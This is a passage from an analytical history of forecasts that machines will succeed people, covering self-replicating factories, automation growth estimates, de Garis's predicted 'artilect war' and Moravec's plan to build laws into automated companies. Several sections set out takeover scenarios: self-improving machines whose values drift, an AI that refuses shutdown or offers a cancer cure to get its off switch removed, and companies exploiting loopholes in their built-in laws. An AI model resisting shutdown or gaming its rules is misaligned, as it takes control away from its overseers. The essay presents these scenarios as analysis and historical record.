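Perhaps their most important addition to Moravec's case was an argument from natural selection. If a change in one machine's program made it neglect its work and concentrate on reproducing, its descendants would soon outnumber the others. Unlike Moravec's machines, which multiply because owners keep choosing to build them, these would multiply without anyone wanting them to. The argument depends on a supply of inherited changes, but engineers can make accidental ones extremely rare by checking each copy of a program against the original. The danger would be greater if the machines could redesign themselves, since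 some changes would then be deliberate and would pass such checks.

The team quoted the physicist James Paul Wesley, who had predicted in 1974 that "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct." They thought this too pessimistic. In their view, people might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, or both might live side by side. They were most excited by a possible partnership in which people lived inside self-reproducing habitats and spread through space with them. They did not explain why machines that no longer needed people would enter or stay in such a partnership.

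### Drexler's states without workers

K. Eric Drexler (1986), an engineer who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, imagined much smaller and faster replicators in his book *Engines of Creation*. His "assemblers" would be machines on the scale of molecules that could put atoms in place to build almost anything, including more assemblers. He calculated that if one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, it would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, as long as the raw materials lasted.

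Drexler worried about what governments would do with such machines. States have always needed people to grow food, make weapons, run offices and raise the next generation of workers. Assemblers could take over production, and advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state that had both could prosper without its people, and so could discard them. He thought the outcome would depend on whom the state served. A government under its citizens' control would merely stop needing them as taxpayers and officials. But totalitarian states had killed millions of people even while depending on their labour, and Drexler feared that these states would kill many more once they no longer needed workers.

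In this argument, the humans who own the machines displace everyone else. The machines need no ambitions and might never disobey an order, so Moravec's readers would not have called this succession or conquest. Drexler's rulers are so dangerous because their machines obey them, although obedience seems to make Moravec's future safer.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, makes a similar argument that requires no nanotechnology. He says governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

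Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and oil revenue has not freed its government from its voters. Retired people in many countries also keep their votes and pensions, although they supply little labour. These cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegian soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who could refuse to carry out a coup, and Drexler's machines would also remove that protection.

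### Current estimates of doubling times

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson says that today's world economy doubles every 15 years, compared with about every thousand years in the farming era. Binder estimates that an economy without human workers could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work and therefore operate robots, but assumes no other new technology.

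His estimate comes from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An automated economy could also build its own workers, so he treats robots and computers as one more kind of equipment. He then uses von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, each supplying enough for the others' growth. Even with construction delays, the economy doubles in well under two years. If people consume half the output, it doubles in about 20 months.

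This is surprisingly close to NASA's assumption of one working year, and it rests on better evidence, since the tables describe real factories. Binder also avoids most of the problem of closure by treating an entire industrial economy as the self-reproducing system. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because they are a small part of total output. But limited supply could still be a problem. Even if chips cost very little, they could limit growth if new chip plants took much longer to build than other factories.

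A shortage of human labour can also limit growth. Binder considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. Workers could move to the remaining tasks, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. If it did not, growth would fall to the rate at which people became more numerous or more productive.

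Growth would also start slowly, because most of the necessary machines do not exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Other estimates give much faster growth. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research organization Forethought, discuss the case for weekly doubling times. Their *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that reproduce without them, and finally builds things with atomic precision, as Drexler imagined.

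Experience could shorten doubling times even before the last phase. If the number of robots took a year to double at first, and each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, there would be 262,000 times as many robots after 18 doublings, in just under five years. The next doubling would take about a week, but the robots probably could not find enough energy and materials to continue.

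A reply to *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong suggests using living things instead. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days and needs no worldwide supply chain. Fruit flies come close to full closure in a very small body, which no engineer has achieved. But they need food made by other organisms, and nobody knows how to turn a mass of insects into useful workers.

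Energy would limit all of these schemes. Humanity uses about 19 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use doubled along with output, it would reach that level in fewer than 13 doublings. After six, the waste heat from nuclear or fossil power would warm the planet nearly as strongly as all human activity does today. Solar power would add less heat but need a lot of land. Binder expects oil to run short after output has grown severalfold, but thinks other sources could sustain growth with a doubling time closer to two years. An automated economy could therefore become far larger than today's, but it could not double every year for a generation without moving into space.

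Binder doubts that governments could prevent this growth, because an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and would be enormously profitable. This is hard to reconcile with his own method, which relies on hundreds of industries buying from one another. Few countries have close to that range of industries, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. Until someone builds a much smaller factory with nearly full closure, the countries that control these chips and equipment could slow growth elsewhere.

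### How far robots build robots

The NASA team proposed to approach full closure in four steps. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, the robots would also make other useful products. Third, they would make their own parts from metal bars and sheets, and fourth, they would start from ore and soil. The team thought a demonstration of the first step, which NASA never built, would take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million.

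Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open a plant in November 1980 in which robots would make other robots. The company expected to produce $70 million worth of equipment in the first year with 100 supervisors. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce.

Robots now do much of the machining and assembly in robot factories, but people still design, maintain and supervise the work, and the plants buy chips, bearings and many other components. Robots have also become much cheaper and more adaptable. Binder reports that some can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about 13,500 dollars. A 30,000-dollar robot that ran day and night and replaced a worker costing 30 dollars an hour would pay for itself in six weeks,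 if power, repairs and computing cost nothing. That would be a strong reason to buy robots even if people still made most of their parts.

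## Hugo de Garis and the artilect war, 1989 to 2008

Moravec and the NASA team tried to work out how machines could multiply. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build an artificial brain, wondered what people would do when they saw such machines coming. He predicted that they would go to war over whether to build artilects, his word for machines far more intelligent than people, and that billions would die. Both armies would be human, and fear of conquest by artilects would start the war, possibly before any artilects existed.

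### How the forecast took shape

In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them. He thought world politics would then focus on which species should be dominant, and called for a world conference on the question.

In May of the same year, he wrote an essay for a philosophy journal, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), describing how a machine that redesigned itself might turn against humanity. He foresaw a military conflict between "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras" (whom he later renamed Terrans), who would try to prevent this. He did not estimate how many people the conflict would kill. At this stage he still had a remedy in mind, a skeleton world government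 strong enough to enforce a ban.

De Garis only later put a death toll on the war. A September 1999 mailing-list post headed *Artilects & stuff* quoted him as saying that a war that killed billions was "almost inevitable" before 2100. He explained how he reached that number in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). He also circulated a book-length draft, *The Artilect War* (2001), which told a story of how the fighting might start and discussed people who would try to become artilects themselves, whom he called Cyborgs.

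The finished book appeared in 2005. According to a reader's review, *Why “The Artilect War” by Hugo de Garis is a Must Read*, the book concludes that the Cosmists will win because of their religious fervour. In the draft, they won only after what might be several wars, decades apart.

De Garis then condensed the argument into *The Artilect War* (2008), an eleven-page paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. The paper made the Cyborgs a separate camp. De Garis had also become more pessimistic about world government. He now expected one to exist by the middle of the century, and expected the Terrans to seize it in a coup and use it to exterminate their opponents.

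### Why an artilect might turn on people

De Garis accepted that engineers could build fairly intelligent machines that always obeyed. He was worried about what he called the "Darwinian artilect", a machine that improves itself by experiment. The 1990 essay reasons as follows:

1. The machine changes parts of itself, tests the results and keeps whatever works.
2. To tell what works, it needs a standard. Its highest-level structures supply one for changes lower down, but nothing stands above them to judge a change to the structures themselves.
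3. Evolution judges changes in living things by whether they help survival, and an artilect may have no other standard to fall back on.
4. Each experiment can create a new artilect that never ages and may refuse to let its makers switch it off. Unless the machines stop experimenting, accept death or leave for space, a growing population uses up scarce resources.
5. Meanwhile, random changes may remove any sympathy for people that the original designers put in.
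6. If materials run short, the artilects might decide to reduce the "ecological load" by getting rid of the hungriest of the inferior species, humanity.

Much of this is an argument for succession, but de Garis argued that the shortage of materials would also be a motive for killing. He probably needed that motive to predict a war, since people seldom take up arms over a gradual loss of market share, though he could have shown without it that people would be harmed.

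The weakest step is the claim that nothing can judge a change to the machine's basic values, since the machine could judge it by the values it already has. Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for the same Memphis conference. He argued that a self-improving machine would try to protect its goals, because a future version with different goals would serve the current ones poorly. A machine that cared about people would therefore refuse a change it expected would make it callous.

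De Garis could reply that the machine might not foresee the change. He called the modifications "random and chancy", and he used this method himself to build neural circuits. In "evolutionary engineering", a program makes random changes to a circuit, tests the results and keeps the best ones. He could measure how well a circuit performed, but he usually did not try to find out how it worked. If artilects also had to improve themselves by a method they could not understand, their values might drift even if they wanted to keep them. The danger therefore depends on how well a machine can predict the effects of changing itself, and a very intelligent one might be much better at this than de Garis was.

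Selection for survival doesn't automatically favour hostility either. As long as people control the electricity and the chip factories, the machines most likely to survive are those that people like and find useful. Dogs evolved under similar conditions. Selection would favour machines that ignored people only once machines could supply themselves, which is the problem of closure again.

De Garis did not think an off switch would help for long. An intelligent machine would know about the switch and could offer its owner a cure for cancer in return for removing it. If the intelligence belonged to a worldwide network, people could destroy it only by wrecking the computers their economy ran on.

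### Why Cosmists would build artilects anyway

De Garis expected millions of people to accept the risk of extinction, and he admitted that part of him agreed with them. He thought building artilects could satisfy a religious impulse in people who could not believe in traditional religion. He also thought that curiosity was in human genes, and that an 80-year human life looked trivial in a universe billions of years old. In the February 2001 essay, he wrote that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings.

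Such figures came from estimates of computing speed. In the 2008 paper, de Garis estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, for a maximum of 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. A hand-held object contains about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the object would process about 10<sup>39</sup> bits a second, roughly 10<sup>23</sup> times as many as a brain, and an artilect the size of an asteroid would process even more.

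But the same paper says that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's speed but nowhere near its intelligence. If speed doesn't measure intelligence, it can hardly measure moral worth. A Cosmist would need another reason to think an artilect's life matters more than a person's, and a further reason to think it matters enough to justify risking everyone's lives.

De Garis used a story to argue for building artilects. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. There will be no plants, no people and no Beethoven. If that would be a tragedy, he reasoned, so would stopping evolution at the human level. The story does make it seem a pity never to build artilects, but it is a much weaker justification for human extinction, because bacteria survived the arrival of larger creatures and are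 still everywhere. A Cosmist who took the comparison seriously could wait to build artilects until people had a good chance of surviving too.

### Why Terrans would strike first

The Terrans, as de Garis described them, argue from self-defence. A householder may shoot a burglar who is killing the family, and Terrans see Cosmists as a threat to every family on Earth. Nobody can calculate the chance that artilects will turn hostile, so Terrans conclude that the only safe choice is to build none. They are also repelled by the idea of children becoming something alien, and they resent Cosmists for risking other people's lives.

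De Garis argued that Terrans would go as far as killing to get a ban, because artilects or advanced Cyborgs, once they existed, could easily defeat any human army. Terrans would therefore have to act while their enemies were still ordinary people. The Cosmists could follow the same reasoning and arm themselves.

Political scientists recognise this as a common cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would usually be better off settling and avoiding the losses of war. One of his answers is that a side that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise not to use its strength later. Cosmists have an extreme form of this problem, because even if they sincerely promised to keep their artilects harmless, they could not bind machines a trillion times cleverer than themselves.

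The Terrans' arithmetic is less convincing. De Garis had them kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. If ten billion people are alive and killing five million would remove the danger, the attack reduces expected deaths as long as the chance of extermination is above 0.05 percent. But de Garis predicted that the Cosmists would retaliate and that billions would die. If the war killed three billion, the chance of extermination would have to be above 30 percent to justify it.

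Terrans could answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations, which makes it far worse than ten billion deaths. But that justifies the war only if the war prevents extinction, and de Garis thought it probably would not, because new Cosmists would keep appearing until they succeeded. If he was right, the Terrans would sacrifice billions of people only to delay extinction. They might still misjudge the war and start it, as governments often have, but anyone who believed de Garis would have a good reason not to.

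### Why becoming a Cyborg would not keep the peace

Some of de Garis's correspondents suggested that people could avoid the conflict by gradually becoming artilects themselves. He thought this was naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. Many people would refuse to change at all, and they would see an advanced Cyborg as "an artilect in human disguise".

His example was a mother who has a grain of artificial brain material put into her newborn baby. Since the grain can process vastly more than the baby's own brain, almost none of the child's thinking will be human. De Garis thought Terrans would say that she had in effect killed her baby. They also wouldn't be able to recognise Cyborgs by sight, which would make them more suspicious of everyone. He therefore expected Cyborgs to bring the first strike closer.

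The example is the most extreme case. Someone with a modest memory implant would be much less alien, and a society might get used to small changes over several generations. But de Garis was right that giving individuals a way out doesn't settle a dispute between groups. The same problem applied to Moravec's uploads, who escaped competition from machines by becoming machines themselves.

### How a ban could fail

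Like Moravec, who thought no society could safely abstain, de Garis believed that rivalry between countries would keep the research going. In 1990 he wrote only of armies that feared the "other side" would build better robot soldiers. By 2001 he had named the United States and China as the rivals. He argued that neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead, and that public protest would only push the work into secret laboratories. Researchers with doubts would resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists on the staff.

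His story in the 2001 draft ends differently. An accident turns the public against intelligent machines, perhaps when a household robot poisons its owners or a trading system wrecks the stock market. The United Nations proposes a limit on machine intelligence, but countries that depend on the industry hold out. Japan, for example, cannot afford to stop if Korea and China carry on. After more accidents and perhaps an embargo, the last of these countries give in. De Garis thought the most probable outcome was that every country would officially become Terran.

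In de Garis's most detailed account, military rivalry only delays a ban, which then fails because governments cannot enforce it against a small conspiracy. A few hundred Cosmists, disguised as miners or a religious order, set up a laboratory on an asteroid and arm themselves with weapons small enough to hide. When the Terrans discover them and threaten to attack, the Cosmists threaten the Earth in return. De Garis called this part of the story speculation. It requires a good deal of luck, because hundreds of people have to keep a secret for many years while developing both the most advanced computers ever made and a weapon that can defeat a planet.

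The story also undermines his picture of a world split in half. By the time its war begins, nearly every government is on one side and a few hundred fugitives are on the other. When he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60, and he thought such an even division would make the war more bitter. But he also noticed that most people, like him, were torn. An even split among people who see both sides is far from a division into two hostile camps, and he himself expected fear to bring the majority to the Terran side in the end.

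### Whether distance would help

In 1990 de Garis suggested that if the two sides could not live together, whole populations of Cosmists could move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and take the consequences. He also saw that Terran politicians might object, because the artilects could come back. In the 2001 draft, the Terrans refuse to allow the work anywhere in space and promise to destroy any colony that declares independence.

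Their fear is reasonable if machines multiply quickly. At the 35 percent annual growth rate used earlier, a journey that separates the two sides for 20 years would give the faster-growing side a thousand times more machines to send back. Distance would protect the Earth only if the artilects had no reason to return, and de Garis thought they would probably find the rest of the universe more interesting.

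In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) wrote that Moravec expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time, while de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space. The two disagreed less about the machines than about the people left behind, who in Moravec's account are willing to let the machines go.

### Where the billions of deaths come from

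In the February 2001 essay, de Garis reached his estimate by extrapolating from about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century, including those from wars, purges and genocides, to the late twenty-first century, when weapons would be better. In 2008 he put the twentieth-century total at about 300 million. The deaths in this table come from his graph of major wars, and the population figures are approximate.

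| War | Deaths on de Garis's graph | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| First World War | 20 million | 1.8 billion | 1% |
| Second World War | 50–100 million | 2.3 billion | 2–4% |
| Artilect war | Billions | 10 billion | At least 20% |

He gave no formula, but if the death toll rose exponentially from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, and kept rising at the same rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, nearly everyone alive. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million, and starting from 5 million lowers the forecast for 2090 to about 1.5 billion.

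Including the Taiping Rebellion also makes the rise look far less steady. It killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people in China between 1850 and 1864, as many as the First World War did half a century later with much more advanced weapons. Since 1945 no war has killed more than several million people, although extending the original line, drawn through 1 million and 75 million deaths, would give about a billion for a major war in 2025.

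This last fact doesn't refute de Garis, because his graph shows how deadly a major war would be. The forecast is plausible as a claim about weapons, since nuclear arsenals have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people since the 1960s and engineered diseases might kill more. But the graph doesn't show how likely such a war is, and the same weapons that raised the possible death toll also made governments more careful to avoid fighting each other.

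The total for political killing supports the forecast even less. It adds up a century of separate events, while the artilect war would be a single event. Many of the victims died in purges, famines and camps, where governments starved, shot or overworked people who could not fight back, and better weapons had little to do with these deaths. They are evidence of what a Terran government with total power might do to Cosmists, but they don't belong on a trend line for the effects of improving technology.

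### Whether deep disagreement leads to war

De Garis compared the dispute he predicted to the one between capitalism and communism, and argued that a dispute over the survival of the species would arouse even stronger passions. The comparison only partly supports his argument. Communist governments killed millions of their own people, and wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions more. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, even though each was convinced that the other threatened its way of life.

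Disagreement about the value of life can also stay bitter for decades without becoming a war. Many American opponents of abortion believe it kills hundreds of thousands of children a year. Extremists among them have murdered at least eleven people and set about 200 fires at clinics since the 1970s, according to the National Abortion Federation. This violence resembles the middle of de Garis's story, when Terrans assassinate company heads and burn robot factories, but it did not escalate further. Nearly everyone on both sides has kept to courts, elections and protest.

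The American dispute over slavery did become a war, and killed around 700,000 people. Each side had its own territory and a government that could raise an army. De Garis seems to have understood that his war needed similar conditions, because he gave the Cosmists first a few friendly countries and then an asteroid. Without territory, they would be a minority living among their opponents, and would be more likely to face persecution than war.

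A government that wanted to stop artilects by force would also have milder options than extermination, because an early strike need not kill millions. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, killing about eleven people. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme in secret, much as de Garis expected Cosmists to do. Attacks of this sort might have to continue for years, and one of them could start a larger war.

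### The camps in 2025 and 2026

De Garis set his war late in the 21st century, so it is too early to say whether he was right about it. Some of his nearer predictions failed. In February 2001 he expected the world to be spending hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing within ten to twenty years, which is more than the world economy produced in 2021. He also thought that researchers would first have to learn in detail how the brain works, but engineers built today's AI without that knowledge. He expected public alarm to come from talking household robots, but most people encounter AI as software.

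De Garis was right that the question would enter politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, so the issue has not simply followed party lines.

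In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published the same month, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should be developed only after it is proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and other wording might produce a narrower gap. Still, the result fits de Garis's guess that most people would lean towards the Terrans better than it fits the roughly even votes at his lectures.

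But many of those people are not Terrans in de Garis's sense, because they would allow superintelligence once it was proven safe. The statement itself would also allow it under some conditions. De Garis insisted that the choice was binary, to build artilects or not. The popular position of "not yet" leaves room to bargain over tests, speed limits and inspections, which gives people less reason to fight.

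Few people openly hold Cosmist views, though some who do are prominent. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, has argued publicly that people should accept succession by AI. The heads of the largest AI companies mostly say instead that their machines will serve humanity. Several of them nevertheless signed a 2023 statement that listed reducing the risk of extinction from AI among the world's priorities, and kept building it, so they accept the same risk as the Cosmists without sharing their religion. De Garis anticipated this position more in his own conduct than in his description of the camps. He warned the public while continuing his research, and predicted that other researchers would feel the same duty to warn.

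There is no sizeable Cyborg movement. Elon Musk has presented his company Neuralink partly as a way for people to keep up with AI, but its brain implants have so far gone to patients, mainly to let paralysed people control computers.

Most of the organised conflict has been lobbying. In 2025 investors and executives from the AI industry put more than 100 million dollars into Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict regulation. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to an opposing group. Both groups therefore have backers who are building advanced AI but disagree about how to regulate it. There has also been some violence. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. De Garis had predicted attacks on company heads, but an attack by one person does not show that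 a Terran army exists.

De Garis's account of the rivalry between the United States and China has held up well. The American government called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In November 2024, however, the two countries' presidents jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrow and hard to verify, but it concerns the kind of military advantage that de Garis thought neither side could give up.

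A ban might also be easier to enforce than de Garis feared. He worried that someone could eventually build an artilect in a basement with cheap equipment. At present, training the most advanced models takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city and depend on chips from a handful of companies. Inspectors could find these centres much more easily than a laboratory inside an asteroid. If better methods made it possible to train such models on a few ordinary computers, a ban would become as hard to enforce as he feared, because governments would have to monitor a very large number of small sites.

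## Moravec's robot economy and its escape into space, 1991 to 1999

De Garis thought people might go to war to stop intelligent machines, but Moravec expected people to buy them. In the 1990s he turned to what everyone would live on afterwards. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) answered only briefly that industry would leave for space, where energy and raw materials were more plentiful, and would pay to keep the Earth as a "nature preserve". He did not explain why machines with no use for the Earth would keep paying for it.

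In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) argued that voters would tax the companies that the machines ran, and that engineers would build those companies to obey the law. He kept this scheme in *Robot* (1998), his most detailed account of how succession might happen, and openly described how it would eventually break down.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected human-level machines to develop from the "universal robot", a machine about the size of a person that would do different jobs by running different programs, as a personal computer does. He predicted four generations of universal robots, each lasting a decade, and compared them to stages in the evolution of the brain.

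In 1991 Moravec explained the differences between his four classes of robot with the example of one that cooks beef Stroganoff in a customer's kitchen and keeps banging its elbow. A reptile-class robot follows a fixed program, so it goes on banging its elbow until the owner moves it or the supplier rewrites the program. A mammal-class robot has several ways to do each step, such as chopping with either hand, and each collision makes it less likely to repeat the choice that led there, so after enough bangs it switches hands. A primate-class robot makes these mistakes beforehand, in a simulation of the kitchen, and usually cooks the meal correctly the first time. A human-class robot can also reason about what it simulates. Its owner could give it a goal as general as "earn a living" or "make more robots", and it would write the program itself.

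The schedule depended on computing power. Work that needed the manufacturer's supercomputers in one decade would run on the robot's own computer in the next. The table gives the power of each robot's computer in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The last column comes from Moravec's 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*.

| Robot | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS, 1993 forecast | MIPS, 1999 forecast |
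|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile-class | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Mammal-class | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Primate-class | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million |
| Human-class | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million |

Moravec's 1993 figure for the human-class robot was less than a third of the ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, that the same essay gave for the whole brain. He did not explain how a robot could match a person with so much less computing power. By 1999 he had raised the robot's requirement 33-fold but still expected it by 2040, because computers were improving faster than he had assumed.

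### How his estimate for a human-level machine changed

Moravec based his later estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. His robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's work. He then scaled this figure up to the whole brain.

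The result depended on how he scaled it. In *Mind Children* he compared numbers of neurons and arrived at 10 trillion operations a second. For *Robot* he compared volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out the whole history:

| Date of estimate | Operations a second | Machine | Expected |
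|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | About the same | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

In 24 years the expected date moved about 46 years later, partly because Moravec was now waiting for a much cheaper machine. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper every 20 years, as he found it had for most of the century, the price of the same computing power takes about 27 years to fall from ten million dollars to a thousand.

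In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were already available. Human-level machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. He had good reason to date succession from that point, because a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces will not multiply.

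The same paper contains a reason to start sooner, though. Robots can copy what other robots have learned, so one very expensive computer could learn a job and supply the result to a million cheap ones. AI companies now work roughly this way. Moravec had concluded by the end of the 1970s that nobody would fund an AI project on the scale of Apollo, but in the 2020s private companies began spending more on AI than Apollo cost.

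The tenfold difference between counting neurons and measuring volume shows how rough the estimate was. But if computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a tenfold error would shift the date by only a little over three years. He also tried to check the figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that Deep Blue had a thirtieth of a brain's power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he could have explained almost any ratio in the same way.

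### Who would have money to spend

Moravec began his account of the robot economy with how money circulates. Most workers in rich countries provide services. They can buy food and manufactured goods because people who work on farms and in factories spend part of their wages on services. When robots take over the farms and factories, that spending stops, because robots "will not engage in frivolous consumption". Money accumulates in the companies, service workers run short of it, and the prices of goods collapse. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

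A company that cannot sell food, however, would eventually stop growing it and make something else. Other companies would still buy metal, energy and more robots. Binder's model implies that an automated economy grows fastest when people consume nothing, so a shortage of human customers might change what the machines produce without slowing production. The danger to people would then go beyond a glut, because they would be bidding against companies for the same land and energy. Economists studied this problem more closely later in the decade.

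Moravec pointed out that the story leaves out the owners. A company can replace its workers with something more efficient, but shareholders keep collecting dividends unless they sell. He compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs and capital in place of land. Townspeople, who ranked between the lords and the serfs, made a living by selling services to the rich and to each other. He did not expect this arrangement to last, because a majority with votes and plenty of free time would refuse to live under a hereditary class of owners.

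### Public trusts and pensions from birth

Moravec credited one remedy to James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus had suggested giving all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and anyone who squandered their stock could work for others.

Moravec preferred to build on the existing American Social Security system, which transfers income from workers to retired people. He expected it to need support from general taxes soon, because there would be too few workers. The government could tax robot companies to provide this support, then keep "lowering the retirement age towards birth" until the pension covered nearly everyone. He liked the word "pension" because it described a comfortable retirement for the whole human race.

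The cost would be manageable. Social Security now pays about 70 million Americans and takes about 5 percent of national income. Paying the same average amount to all 340 million would take about a quarter of national income. If automation made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take 2 or 3 percent of it, and taxpayers could afford much larger ones.

Albus's trusts and Moravec's pensions would distribute similar amounts of money, but voters could take away a pension, whereas a shareholder has a legal claim that doesn't depend on the next election. By 1998, however, Moravec had come to doubt that shareholders would keep their incomes. According to *We, robots?*, Dewdney's (1999) review of *Robot*, Moravec predicted that capitalism would end within a century because companies that paid their owners would lose out to companies that did not. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected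 whole corporations to exist without human employees or investors.

Paying dividends to shareholders is a form of the "parasitic drag" that Moravec described in his early essays. Suppose two companies each earn 20 percent a year on their capital, and the first pays a quarter of its earnings to its owners while the second reinvests everything. After 50 years the second company is about eight times as large. The first company's owners have still done well, since their dividends have grown by 15 percent a year. They lose their income only if the larger company drives theirs out of business. They could avoid this by taking no dividends, but then they could never spend their fortune.

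A tax avoids the problem as long as every company pays it, because then no company gains an advantage. That made the pension the safer choice on Moravec's assumptions, but people's income would depend entirely on their ability to make companies pay.

### How people would stay in charge

Moravec gave people two means of control. They would be the only voters, as he saw no reason to extend the vote to robots, and the vote would be "one of the very few advantages humans retain". They would also set the companies' goals. In his robots, powerful reasoning programs make the plans, but much simpler modules rate outcomes as good or bad. He proposed to build automated companies in the same way and to write the law into the part that rates outcomes. This might include all of corporate law, along with human rights and rules against monopoly.

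A company built this way would not want to cheat, and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage. He argued that enslaving people takes force and constant vigilance because they have inherited other motives, but engineers can make a robot that enjoys its role.

Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so people would need to tune the laws for a while before they worked as intended. An accident or a malicious person might produce a rogue company, and law-abiding companies would have a built-in duty to suppress it, by refusing to trade with it or by force. Rules against monopoly would split any company that grew too large.

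Moravec described these safeguards to Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*. Platt objected that the police rules were just more rules, meant to fix the problem of robots breaking the earlier ones, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the companies' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

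Moravec's rules for having companies police each other are probably weaker than he thought. They work against a company that goes wrong on its own, through a fault or sabotage. But if every company has the same laws built in, a loophole that one finds is open to all of them, and the companies that should enforce the law have as much reason to use it as the offender. Splitting up large companies doesn't help, since the parts inherit the same laws. People would have to notice the loophole themselves, and by then the companies would be far better than people at interpreting the law.

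### Taxes, customers and voters

Moravec touched on another weakness, tax competition. Once companies need no workers, they can settle anywhere, and he expected poor countries to attract them with lower taxes and so catch up. But he also wrote that communities which taxed too heavily would drive companies away and so "learn modesty of expectation". If every community can attract companies by taxing them slightly less than its neighbours do, taxes could fall until they barely cover the cost of having the companies there, and the pensions would fall too.

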